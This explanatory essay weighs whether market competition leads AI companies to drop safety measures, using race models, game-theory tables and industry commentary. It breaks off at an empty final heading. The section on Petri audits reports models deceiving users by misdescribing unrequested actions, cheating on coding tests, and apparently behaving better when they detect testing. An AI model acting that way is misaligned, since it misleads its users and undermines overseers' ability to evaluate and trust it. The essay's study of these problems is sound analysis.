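# Whether Competition Pushes AI Firms to Shed Safety Costs

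## What safety costs are and when a firm has reason to cut them

A safety cost is anything an AI company gives up to make a system safer or more secure, such as money, computing power, time, performance or sales. A company loses sales, for example, when a cautious model refuses requests that customers would have paid for. The trade-off is clearest just before a release. A firm with a finished model that does well on ordinary tasks can release it immediately, or it can spend another three months and several million dollars testing for dangerous behaviour, training some of it away and building filters against misuse. If it waits, it will release a safer model, but its rivals will have had three months to sign up customers.

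People who study AI disagree about which choice competition favours. Some expect rivals to push each other into cutting these costs. Others think customers want safe products, so the firm that waits will win them. Still others think the law determines the choice, through liability for harm and rules that bind every firm. The term for the cost comes from AI alignment research, and the terms for the reasons a firm might not pay it come from economics.

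### The alignment tax

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The idea that this takes extra work is older than the phrase "alignment tax". In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities) takes longer to build, because it needs extra code and testing and because a careful team can't always do things the fastest way. He compared a responsible project that hurries where it can with one that cuts every corner, where both have the same ideas and computing power. He expected the responsible project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Nobody had built either kind of AGI, so he based this estimate on analogies with things like space probes and secure operating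 systems.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano brought the term *alignment tax* into use in a talk in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for the term lists the talk as the first recorded use and adds that Christiano credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He put the slides online that October in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In a comment, the researcher Rohin Shah explained the tax as the extra technical cost of safety and described part of policy work as improving society's ability to pay it.

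The usual definition of the alignment tax today, from the forum LessWrong, is the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. It includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance. If the tax is zero, aligning a system loses nothing, so developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none at all. Real systems presumably fall in between. For these, Christiano saw two ways forward. Companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

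OpenAI had made the commercial worry explicit by 2022, when it published its work on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. In a passage that Wiktionary quotes, the developers wanted a method that avoided an alignment tax, because the tax would encourage people to use models that were better at the relevant tasks but not aligned.

### Performance, development and delay costs

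How strong that incentive is depends on the form the cost takes. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. If the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive lead, a project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and quality decide which project wins.

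Jan Leike, then head of safety work at OpenAI, divided costs in nearly the same way in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, with InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT in mind.

A performance cost is a worse product. While training the first InstructGPT, OpenAI saw scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and recovered most of the loss, though not all, by mixing text from the original training back in. Leike proposed measuring such losses in computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more of it per answer to match the unaligned model, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one therefore carries a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, for three extra answers on each of those tasks. (Leike's figure is 40%, which counts the first answer too.)

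Development costs are what the firm spends on researchers, computing power, and people to rate the model's answers in order to align it. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 had. Most of that spending did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort, although firms tend to put larger teams on more expensive models. Such a cost burdens a large firm less than a small one because the large firm can spread it over more business.

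The third kind of safety cost is delay. For GPT-3, OpenAI had to collect prompts and example answers, train on them, collect comparisons between answers, train again and then evaluate the result, with debugging during most of these steps. This took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, reusing code and data had cut it to three months, but Leike did not expect that saving to carry over to much stronger models. Once a model does work that people struggle to check, the old training method no longer suffices, and the firm has to develop a new one before it can release the finished model.

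Leike thought firms in a competitive market could bear very little of any of these safety costs. If several companies have about equally capable models and one adds a safety measure that makes its model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to leave. Switching is especially easy for businesses that connect their own software to a model over the internet. Leike therefore thought that even a 10% performance tax "might be prohibitive". His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. Leike conceded that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. The 10% figure is an informed guess and wasn't measured.

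The argument applies only where nobody enforces the same alignment standards on all firms. Leike also attributed only part of the pressure to competition. A company with no rivals would still earn less from a weaker model and lose revenue for every day it held back a model that customers wanted. Competition adds the risk that those customers will switch to a rival and not return.

The same percentages look harmless when an AI system doesn't have to compete in a market. Leike considered systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose. If that research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11%, which a well-funded developer could afford.

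Some safety measures improve the product, an effect called a negative alignment tax. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers developed RLHF, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that the leading companies all adopted it because they could not compete without it. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, raters preferred an InstructGPT model trained with RLHF, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

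One reader of the essay on negative taxes objected that RLHF combines two things, rewarding helpful answers and rewarding harmless ones, and that a company could tell raters to reward only the helpful ones. The product would probably not suffer, and users who dislike refusals would like it better. This objection seems right. A firm decides about each measure separately where it can, so the popularity of RLHF as a whole is weak evidence that firms will keep the refusals.

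### The firm's decision rule

To decide whether to keep a safety measure, a firm has to compare what the measure costs with what it brings in.

When an AI system causes harm, the company that made it bears part of the damage through refunds, lost customers, repair work and a fall in its share price. This is its private loss. The rest, the outside loss, falls on everyone else. Economists call a cost or benefit that a firm's choice imposes on others an externality, and the firm leaves it out when deciding what to do. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) applies the term to misaligned AI as a whole, defining the externality as the extra cost humanity bears because the system is misaligned. It proposes a Pigouvian tax, which is an actual tax set in proportion to the harm. Its example formula is T = RM, where R is the system's revenue and M is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1.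 A firm would pay nothing on a perfectly aligned system and all of the system's revenue on a wholly misaligned one. However, M is hard to measure, and the tax would be small for a system that earned little but did great damage.

A firm may also fail to profit from benefits to its own customers if the customers can't see those benefits. Suppose half of AI assistants are secure and worth $100 to a buyer, half are insecure and worth $60, and buyers can't tell which is which, so they will pay about $80, the average value. If a secure assistant costs $85 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and drops out. Once buyers realize that only insecure assistants remain, the price falls to $60. Buyers can no longer get a secure assistant, although they would have paid more than $85 for one they could identify. This is called a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

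The decision rule can now be put in one line. A profit-seeking firm keeps a safety measure if

S + L + P > C

where S is the profit on extra sales the measure brings, L the private losses it avoids, P the legal penalties it avoids, and C its cost, including any sales it drives away. L and P are expected values, the size of a loss times the fall in its probability. The outside loss does not appear.

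In a hypothetical case, a misuse filter costs a firm $6 million a year to run and another $4 million in lost profit, because it sometimes blocks legitimate work and drives customers away. C is therefore $10 million. The filter also brings in $3 million from cautious clients who choose the firm because of it, and it reduces expected fines by $1 million. It cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. Such an incident would cost the firm $80 million, so L is $4 million. The benefits total $8 million, which is less than C, so the firm drops the filter. If the same incident would cost outsiders $800 million, however, the filter was saving them an expected $40 million a year.

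If a court or a statute makes the firm pay a tenth of the outside loss, the firm stands to lose another $4 million without the filter. The total rises to $12 million, so the firm keeps the filter, even though the technology has not changed. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a measure can change from an alignment tax to an "alignment subsidy" if building a system to comply with the law lowers its maker's liability.

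A common rule, which binds all competitors at once, instead changes how many customers a firm gains or loses by running the filter. If every rival must run the same filter, customers who dislike it can't switch to a firm without one, and the cost falls from $10 million to $6 million. The firm also loses the $3 million from cautious clients, since the filter no longer sets it apart. That leaves the firm $1 million short instead of $2 million. Any one company could still win customers by quietly switching its filter off, so the rule also needs a penalty that firms expect to pay if they break it.

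*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a similar condition in a mathematical model of AI systems that people copy or discard. In the model, selection favours aligned systems when the extra reward people give them covers the cost of alignment.

The rule breaks the dispute into factual questions. C can be measured as the computing power, performance and time a firm gives up for safety measures. S depends on whether buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one and will pay more for the safe one. L and P depend on who bears the harm when something goes wrong and on the legal consequences. Rivals' actions affect both S and C, and in a race for a single large prize they may outweigh everything else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts ordinary product development, where safety testing at worst loses a firm some money and reputation,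 with a race to AGI, in which companies often treat safety and capability as substitutes.

The rule doesn't account for conscience. Founders may keep a measure at a loss because they believe in it, and a firm with patient investors can do so for years. Whether they keep it as the loss grows depends on how they choose to act, which can't be calculated from the costs.

### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

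Much of the disagreement about competition comes from people picturing different accidents. If an AI system gives a lawyer a wrong citation or deletes a programmer's files, the injured party is the customer, who notices, complains and may leave. Preventing such failures raises S and L directly. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* accepts only in part that people will spend more on making AI safe enough as they give it more critical tasks, because markets take time to adapt and AI is moving faster than they do. Self-interest also has limits in protecting the firm itself, since a company that expects to fail if it falls behind may sensibly accept a higher risk of a ruinous accident to keep up.

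The victim of a cyberattack never bought the model, so they can't punish its maker by taking their business elsewhere. The attacker may well be a customer, and would prefer a model without safeguards against such attacks. Honest users gain little from these safeguards and sometimes find them in their way. In a catastrophe, the gap between the harm done and the firm's own loss is even wider, because a firm can't lose more than it owns, however many people it harms.

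People who say that safety sells are mostly thinking of failures that hurt the customer, such as a lawyer or programmer, while those who expect competition to weaken safety are usually thinking of cyberattacks or catastrophes, which mostly hurt outsiders. Both can be right about their own cases. Liability matters most when outsiders are hurt, because it can make the firm pay for some of the harm. Many failures hurt both customers and outsiders. If an AI agent with access to a hospital's records leaks them, the hospital is a customer and will be furious, but most of the people harmed are its patients.

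## The case that competition erodes safety

People who hold this view argue that competition can lead an AI company to cut safety even if it fears a disaster and correctly estimates its own losses from one.

In a simple example, two firms compete with even odds for a prize worth 100, such as leadership of a market. Cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount. It also adds 5 points to the risk of a disaster, in which each firm would lose 100. If both firms keep their safety measures, each expects 50. If only one cuts, it expects 60 from the prize less 5 for the disaster risk, while its rival expects 40 less 5. If both cut, the odds are even again, but the disaster risk is 10%.

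| | Rival keeps safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps safety | 50 | 35 |
| Firm cuts safety | 55 | 40 |

Each firm gains 5 by cutting safety spending, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut, and each ends up with 10 less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table includes only the two firms' payoffs, so they would both cut even if a disaster hurt no one else.

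Whether a firm cuts safety measures depends on how much it would itself lose in a disaster. In this example, cutting raises the firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10, but adds an expected loss of 5% of what a disaster would cost it. The gain and the expected loss are equal if a disaster would cost the firm 200. If it would cost 300, cutting gains 10 and loses 15, so the firm keeps its safety measures whatever its rival does. A company worth less than 200, twice the prize, always cuts because it can't lose more than it is worth.

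### More rivals and closer rivals

The example assumes how much cutting safety raises the chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how far teams would cut safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. In their model, each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

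Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is low.

"Racing to the Precipice" calculates the equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower, where μ is the maximum capability and e is the enmity between teams. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity among the five lowers it to 20%.

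The formulas also give the risk when teams know more, again with μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader that knows its closest rival's capability takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and two nearly equal teams take almost no precautions. Extra teams usually add risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.

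*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

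Dziuda explained why firms may join a dangerous race in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe hurts a firm whether it took part or not, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose the prize is 100, a disaster costs every firm 200, and any race at all carries a 40% risk of one. A firm whose rival is already racing expects to lose 80 if it stays out. If it joins, it has an even chance of the prize whenever the disaster doesn't happen. That chance is worth 30, which cuts its expected loss to 50, so it joins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls conditions like these, in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can while expecting a loss, the "suicide region".

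Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep spending billions to build it. A rule that applied to every firm would relieve the pressure on each of them, so asking for one can be self-interested.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which cheaper computing power can make an AI race more dangerous, even though it lets firms afford more safety. Each firm buys computing power at a market price and splits it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The effect of the price depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, which the paper treats as the size of the safety tax. If safety and performance respond equally well to extra computing power, a lower price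 makes the race more dangerous when doubling performance more than halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, and safer when it reduces those odds by less than half.

A large enough subsidy to a single firm brings the risk close to zero, because the favoured firm no longer has to worry about being overtaken and can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk, and often does when the favoured firm is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals. A government that wants to back the responsible developer therefore has to give it a large subsidy or none. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that extra resources for each firm can improve safety, especially when there are few firms.

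### Racing on speed alone

Competition can raise the danger even when no firm cuts its safety effort. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds safety effort fixed at 5% of each lab's computing power and varies only the speed of development. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab has learned more by the time its models become dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

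When the three labs race, they put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that is best for them as a group, they would finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 5.8%.

The choice to delay by one more month shows the reason for the gap most clearly. A month's delay costs the group 0.25% in discounting, because money that arrives later is worth less. The group should therefore wait as long as another month takes more than 0.25% off the cumulative hazard (roughly, the risk added up over the whole period). A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75%. Waiting would also put it behind in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. It therefore waits only if a month's delay takes about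 8.3% off the hazard, 33 times the group's threshold.

These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it only to 3.8%. The best common rule is also close to a halt, with 0.06% of computing power going to capability research. If a rule could delay the finish by twelve months at most, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

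Gan also asked what one careful lab could achieve alone. If it cuts its research to that same 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals don't always respond that way. When one of the three labs slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value. If it is worth less, they speed up.

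Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model the race continues as before. Audits could still lead labs to devote more to safety. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. The 53.6% figure is so high partly because the labs respond by raising capability research to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. They can do this only because the model ignores revenue from customers. A real lab would have to keep serving them, so Gan may underestimate how much the audits could reduce the risk.

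### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now, or test it and release it later. In the model, the firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market afterwards, because it collects users' data and its customers find switching inconvenient.

Suppose two firms use the same technology, which has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and one period of testing would show whether it is safe. A safe product earns 100 across the whole market in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs its makers 450 in liability. An untested release loses 10 on average in the first period, because expected earnings are 80 (80% of 100) and expected liability is 90 (20% of 450). If both firms wait for the test, each expects to earn 40 from its half of the market in the second period.

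Now suppose that a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. If only one firm rushes, it expects to lose 10 in the first period and make 56 in the second, for a total of 46, while the firm that waits expects 24. If both rush, each expects 35. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms rush.

The result depends heavily on the head start. If the first firm keeps only 60% of the market, rushing alone earns it 38, less than the 40 it would earn if both firms waited. But if its rival rushes, a firm earns 35 by rushing too and only 32 by waiting. Each firm therefore does whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both rush, a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. If the first firm keeps only 55%, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

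Competition can also make firms wait too long. When a firm's own tests are unreliable and its rival's technology is similar, it learns most about safety by watching what happens to the rival's product. Each firm then has a reason to let the other go first, and fewer may release early than would maximise their joint profits. For a given head start, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the model's outcome shifts from a race to the bottom to excessive waiting, and then to no early release at all. The danger of a race to the bottom is therefore greatest with products that are probably safe, because the expected loss from releasing them early is small and the head start is worth having.

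### Newcomers under less scrutiny

The firms in these models mostly start as equals, but in practice a large company attracts more attention from regulators and the public than a start-up does. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how this affects competition. It replaces language models with linear regression, a much simpler statistical method whose errors shrink with more data in a similar way. Each company chooses what share of its training data to label with the best-performing answers and what share with the safest. A company suffers reputational damage if its model is too unsafe, and the safety requirement is stricter for the established company.

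A newcomer can match an established rival that has unlimited data, using only a finite amount of its own, because the safety requirement pulls the rival's model away from the best-performing answers and no amount of data makes up for that. An established firm with limited data also loses some of its advantage as it grows. Calculations based on a figure for how language models improve with data show a middle range in which, when the established firm collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much to match it. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs hardly any more data.

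This result adds to the case because safety can erode here without any firm lowering its standards. Customers who care about performance move to a newcomer whose standards were always lower. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as its safety limit approaches the established firm's, and disappears if the safest answer is also the best one. The advantage may also be temporary, since a newcomer that wins many customers will start to attract the same scrutiny as the established firm.

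### If the prize is shared or the disaster ruins the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score wins everything, however small its lead. Real races involve more luck than that. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager, assumes that a small lead only improves a firm's odds of winning. The less a lead matters, the safer the race is under most of the conditions they tried, because firms gain less by cutting corners. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities then often makes the race safer, since firms that learn they are far apart in capability compete less hard. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive also reduces the danger, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

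This weakens the case. If customers can easily switch to a better model that comes out six months later, arriving first is worth much less, and a firm would sacrifice less safety to do it. But 49% is still far above the 5.8% under a common rule, and a firm can have some reason to hurry without expecting to win the whole market.

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, firms race instead of slowing down, even though a catastrophe would ruin the winner as well.

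A large enough threat of ruin does deter firms from racing flat out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year when racing and by 5% when keeping pace with safety research, both do better at the slower pace once the disaster risk exceeds about 5% a year. Even then, they may not slow down. When the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium.

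*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a simpler version of this argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even if the other cooperates. But the essay points out that nobody wants to build a superintelligent AI alone if it is likely enough to kill its builders. The game is then a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. If W is the value of winning, D the harm of doom and q the probability of doom, building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q must be below W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, and some heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more.

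The earlier example, with a prize of 100, a disaster cost of 200 and a 40% risk of disaster, was a stag hunt too. Either firm would join a race that had already begun, but a firm that started one alone could expect to gain 60 from the prize and lose 80 from disaster, a net loss of 20. Two firms that trusted each other would both stay out.

The essay concedes that the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below the limit. For companies, that limit can be high. A firm that cares only about profit, is worth 100 and could gain another 300 will race even if no one else does, as long as the chance of ruin is below 75%. The limit is low only for people who count their own deaths, or everyone's, as part of the loss. One commenter noted that even they may have a reason to hurry, because a successful superintelligence might save them from ageing. Firms also disagree about the risk, and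 one optimistic firm is enough to start the race.

In a stag hunt, each side also has to know what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a long lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks away, provided they can see it. AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem more realistic, although the companies' unreleased models remain hidden. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), low trust between the firms makes disaster certain, while high trust makes an endless race between two rational firms very unlikely.

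*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related objection to the prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that one player's choice has no effect on the other's. The paper argues that in a real contest, a decision to race makes the opponent more likely to race, so the gain from racing is smaller than the table shows.

People playing such a game do seem to respond this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants, each racing against one other person. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

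The researchers had expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, with players much more likely to choose unsafe development after the other player had. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed. Because the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, the experiment doesn't show whether people would hold back if a disaster would ruin both.

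## The case that safety sells

In most of the race models, customers never choose a product because it is safe. People who think safety sells consider this a serious omission. They expect many safety measures to bring in enough business to cover their cost, so even a firm that cared nothing for outsiders would keep those measures.

### What a safety-minded company gains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns most of its revenue from businesses. In a Stanford conversation introduced by McDowell (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, argued that these customers have no use for an unsafe model, since no business wants Claude to make up more facts or give more harmful answers. Until recently, she saw no conflict between safety and revenue because businesses dislike risk, which made it "really good for business to be safe".

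A reputation for safety also protects later sales. A firm bears the loss when clients leave after a failure, so it has a reason to test its models, but only if it expects clients to hear about the failure and blame the model. Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits the company's emphasis on safety with reassuring corporate buyers.

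Safety can also raise profits by attracting staff. If good researchers prefer to work for a company that takes the dangers seriously, that company will build better models, and even people who never think about safety will buy them. But recruits judge an employer as a whole, so a company with a well-known safety team could drop a costly filter that few applicants had heard of and still keep its appeal.

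Safety research can also improve the product, as it did with RLHF, but the payoff may come late or never. Anthropic invested early in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that this work still had no commercial use after three or four years. A firm that judged research by its expected sales would probably have stopped funding it.

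The analyst Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic's beliefs about safety hold its business together. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (June 2026), he described a "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". Researchers get to build an extraordinarily powerful machine and to see themselves as the people responsible enough to do it. OpenAI, by contrast, was a research lab that ended up running a hugely popular consumer product. Thompson thinks the resulting internal conflict drove away many of OpenAI's best people, often to Anthropic, and helps explain why OpenAI lost its lead.

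Thompson also noticed how often Anthropic's safety decisions suit its commercial interests. For example, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses whose contracts had promised it would keep none. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch misuse and would not train on it, but data on real use is also what an AI company most needs to improve its models. Thompson believes the safety reasons are sincere, and compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for users, often correctly. He finds the arrangement effective but also frightening, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

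Thompson's argument explains well why a safety-minded company can win, but it gives less reason to expect safe products. If the company's mission and business interests rarely conflict, nobody learns what it would do when they did.

### The race to the top

The benefits so far go to one company. In Dario Amodei's theory, they might spread to its rivals through a "race to the top," which Fortune (2025) describes as companies competing to build safer systems instead of racing to the bottom.

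In the 2024 interview, Amodei used interpretability as his example. Applicants often came to Anthropic because of that work, and he told them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Other companies soon started interpretability teams. Amodei thought some were inspired by the work and others didn't want to look irresponsible by comparison. Anthropic then lost its advantage and had to find something new to lead on. He welcomed this because the aim was to change every company's incentives.

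Competition can create a prisoner's dilemma that pushes firms to adopt safety measures rather than drop them. Suppose two firms each make a profit of 100. A safety measure costs 10, and a firm that has it alone takes 15 in profit from the other. The first firm to adopt it earns 105 and leaves its rival with 85. The rival does better to adopt it too, which brings both firms to 90. Both would earn more if neither had the measure, but a firm that dropped it alone would fall to 85. If the measure attracted only 5 in profit, though, the first firm to adopt it would end up with 95, so neither would adopt it.

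Anthropic also publishes its safety research, which makes it easier for rivals to copy. Its best example of a practice that rivals copied is the responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments to add security and safeguards as models become more dangerous. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that Anthropic released the first one and other companies followed within a few months.

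*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) divides Anthropic's founding argument in two. The first half is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-minded companies must stay at the forefront. The second is the race to the top, in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety work. Dubach thinks the first half is holding up but the second is in trouble. Whether rivals keep copying Anthropic probably depends on why it is winning. If customers choose Claude because it is safe, its success should make rivals copy the safety work faster, but if they choose it because it writes good code, rivals will work on code instead.

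Firms can also copy a policy document easily, but keeping its promises can be expensive. Anthropic itself loosened its policy in 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

### Has competition made models better aligned?

Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believes competition is already pushing AI firms towards safety. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. The main evidence comes from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. In a Petri test, one AI model invents a realistic situation and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. Another model then reads the conversation and scores it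 for faults such as deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. Developers can then try to improve these scores from one version to the next.

The original results support Rinehart on the trend. In October 2025 Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to about 0.44 for the worst models. Anthropic's follow-up, *Petri 2.0* (2026), used 181 scenarios, two auditing models and three judges, giving 1,086 scores for each model tested. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. The data also show Rinehart's exception, Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok 4 deceived users at an unusually high rate, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it.

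The scores are rough, and Anthropic called the first round "very provisional". Many models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. More realistic scenarios cut the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by only about half. The three judges were models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the models they scored included ones from the same companies.

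Even if the improvement is real, competition may not have caused it. Rinehart relies on *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a post in which Jan Leike, by then head of alignment at Anthropic, attributed the same progress to fairly simple changes in training. Earlier in 2025 the trend had worried Leike, because new models were lying more or cheating on coding tests. Companies were under the same competitive pressure when they released those models as when they released the better ones, and xAI was under it too when it released Grok 4.

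A simpler explanation is that companies fix misbehaviour once they can measure it and users complain about it. Programmers, for example, complain when an AI assistant cheats on tests.

Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, stopping AI development would keep people from learning how to make it safe. Trial and error works for mistakes that a company can survive and study. Rinehart concedes that the trend may not hold for much more capable models, and Leike warned that alignment is still "on easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as better aligned than before, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

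### Competition among the firms that use AI

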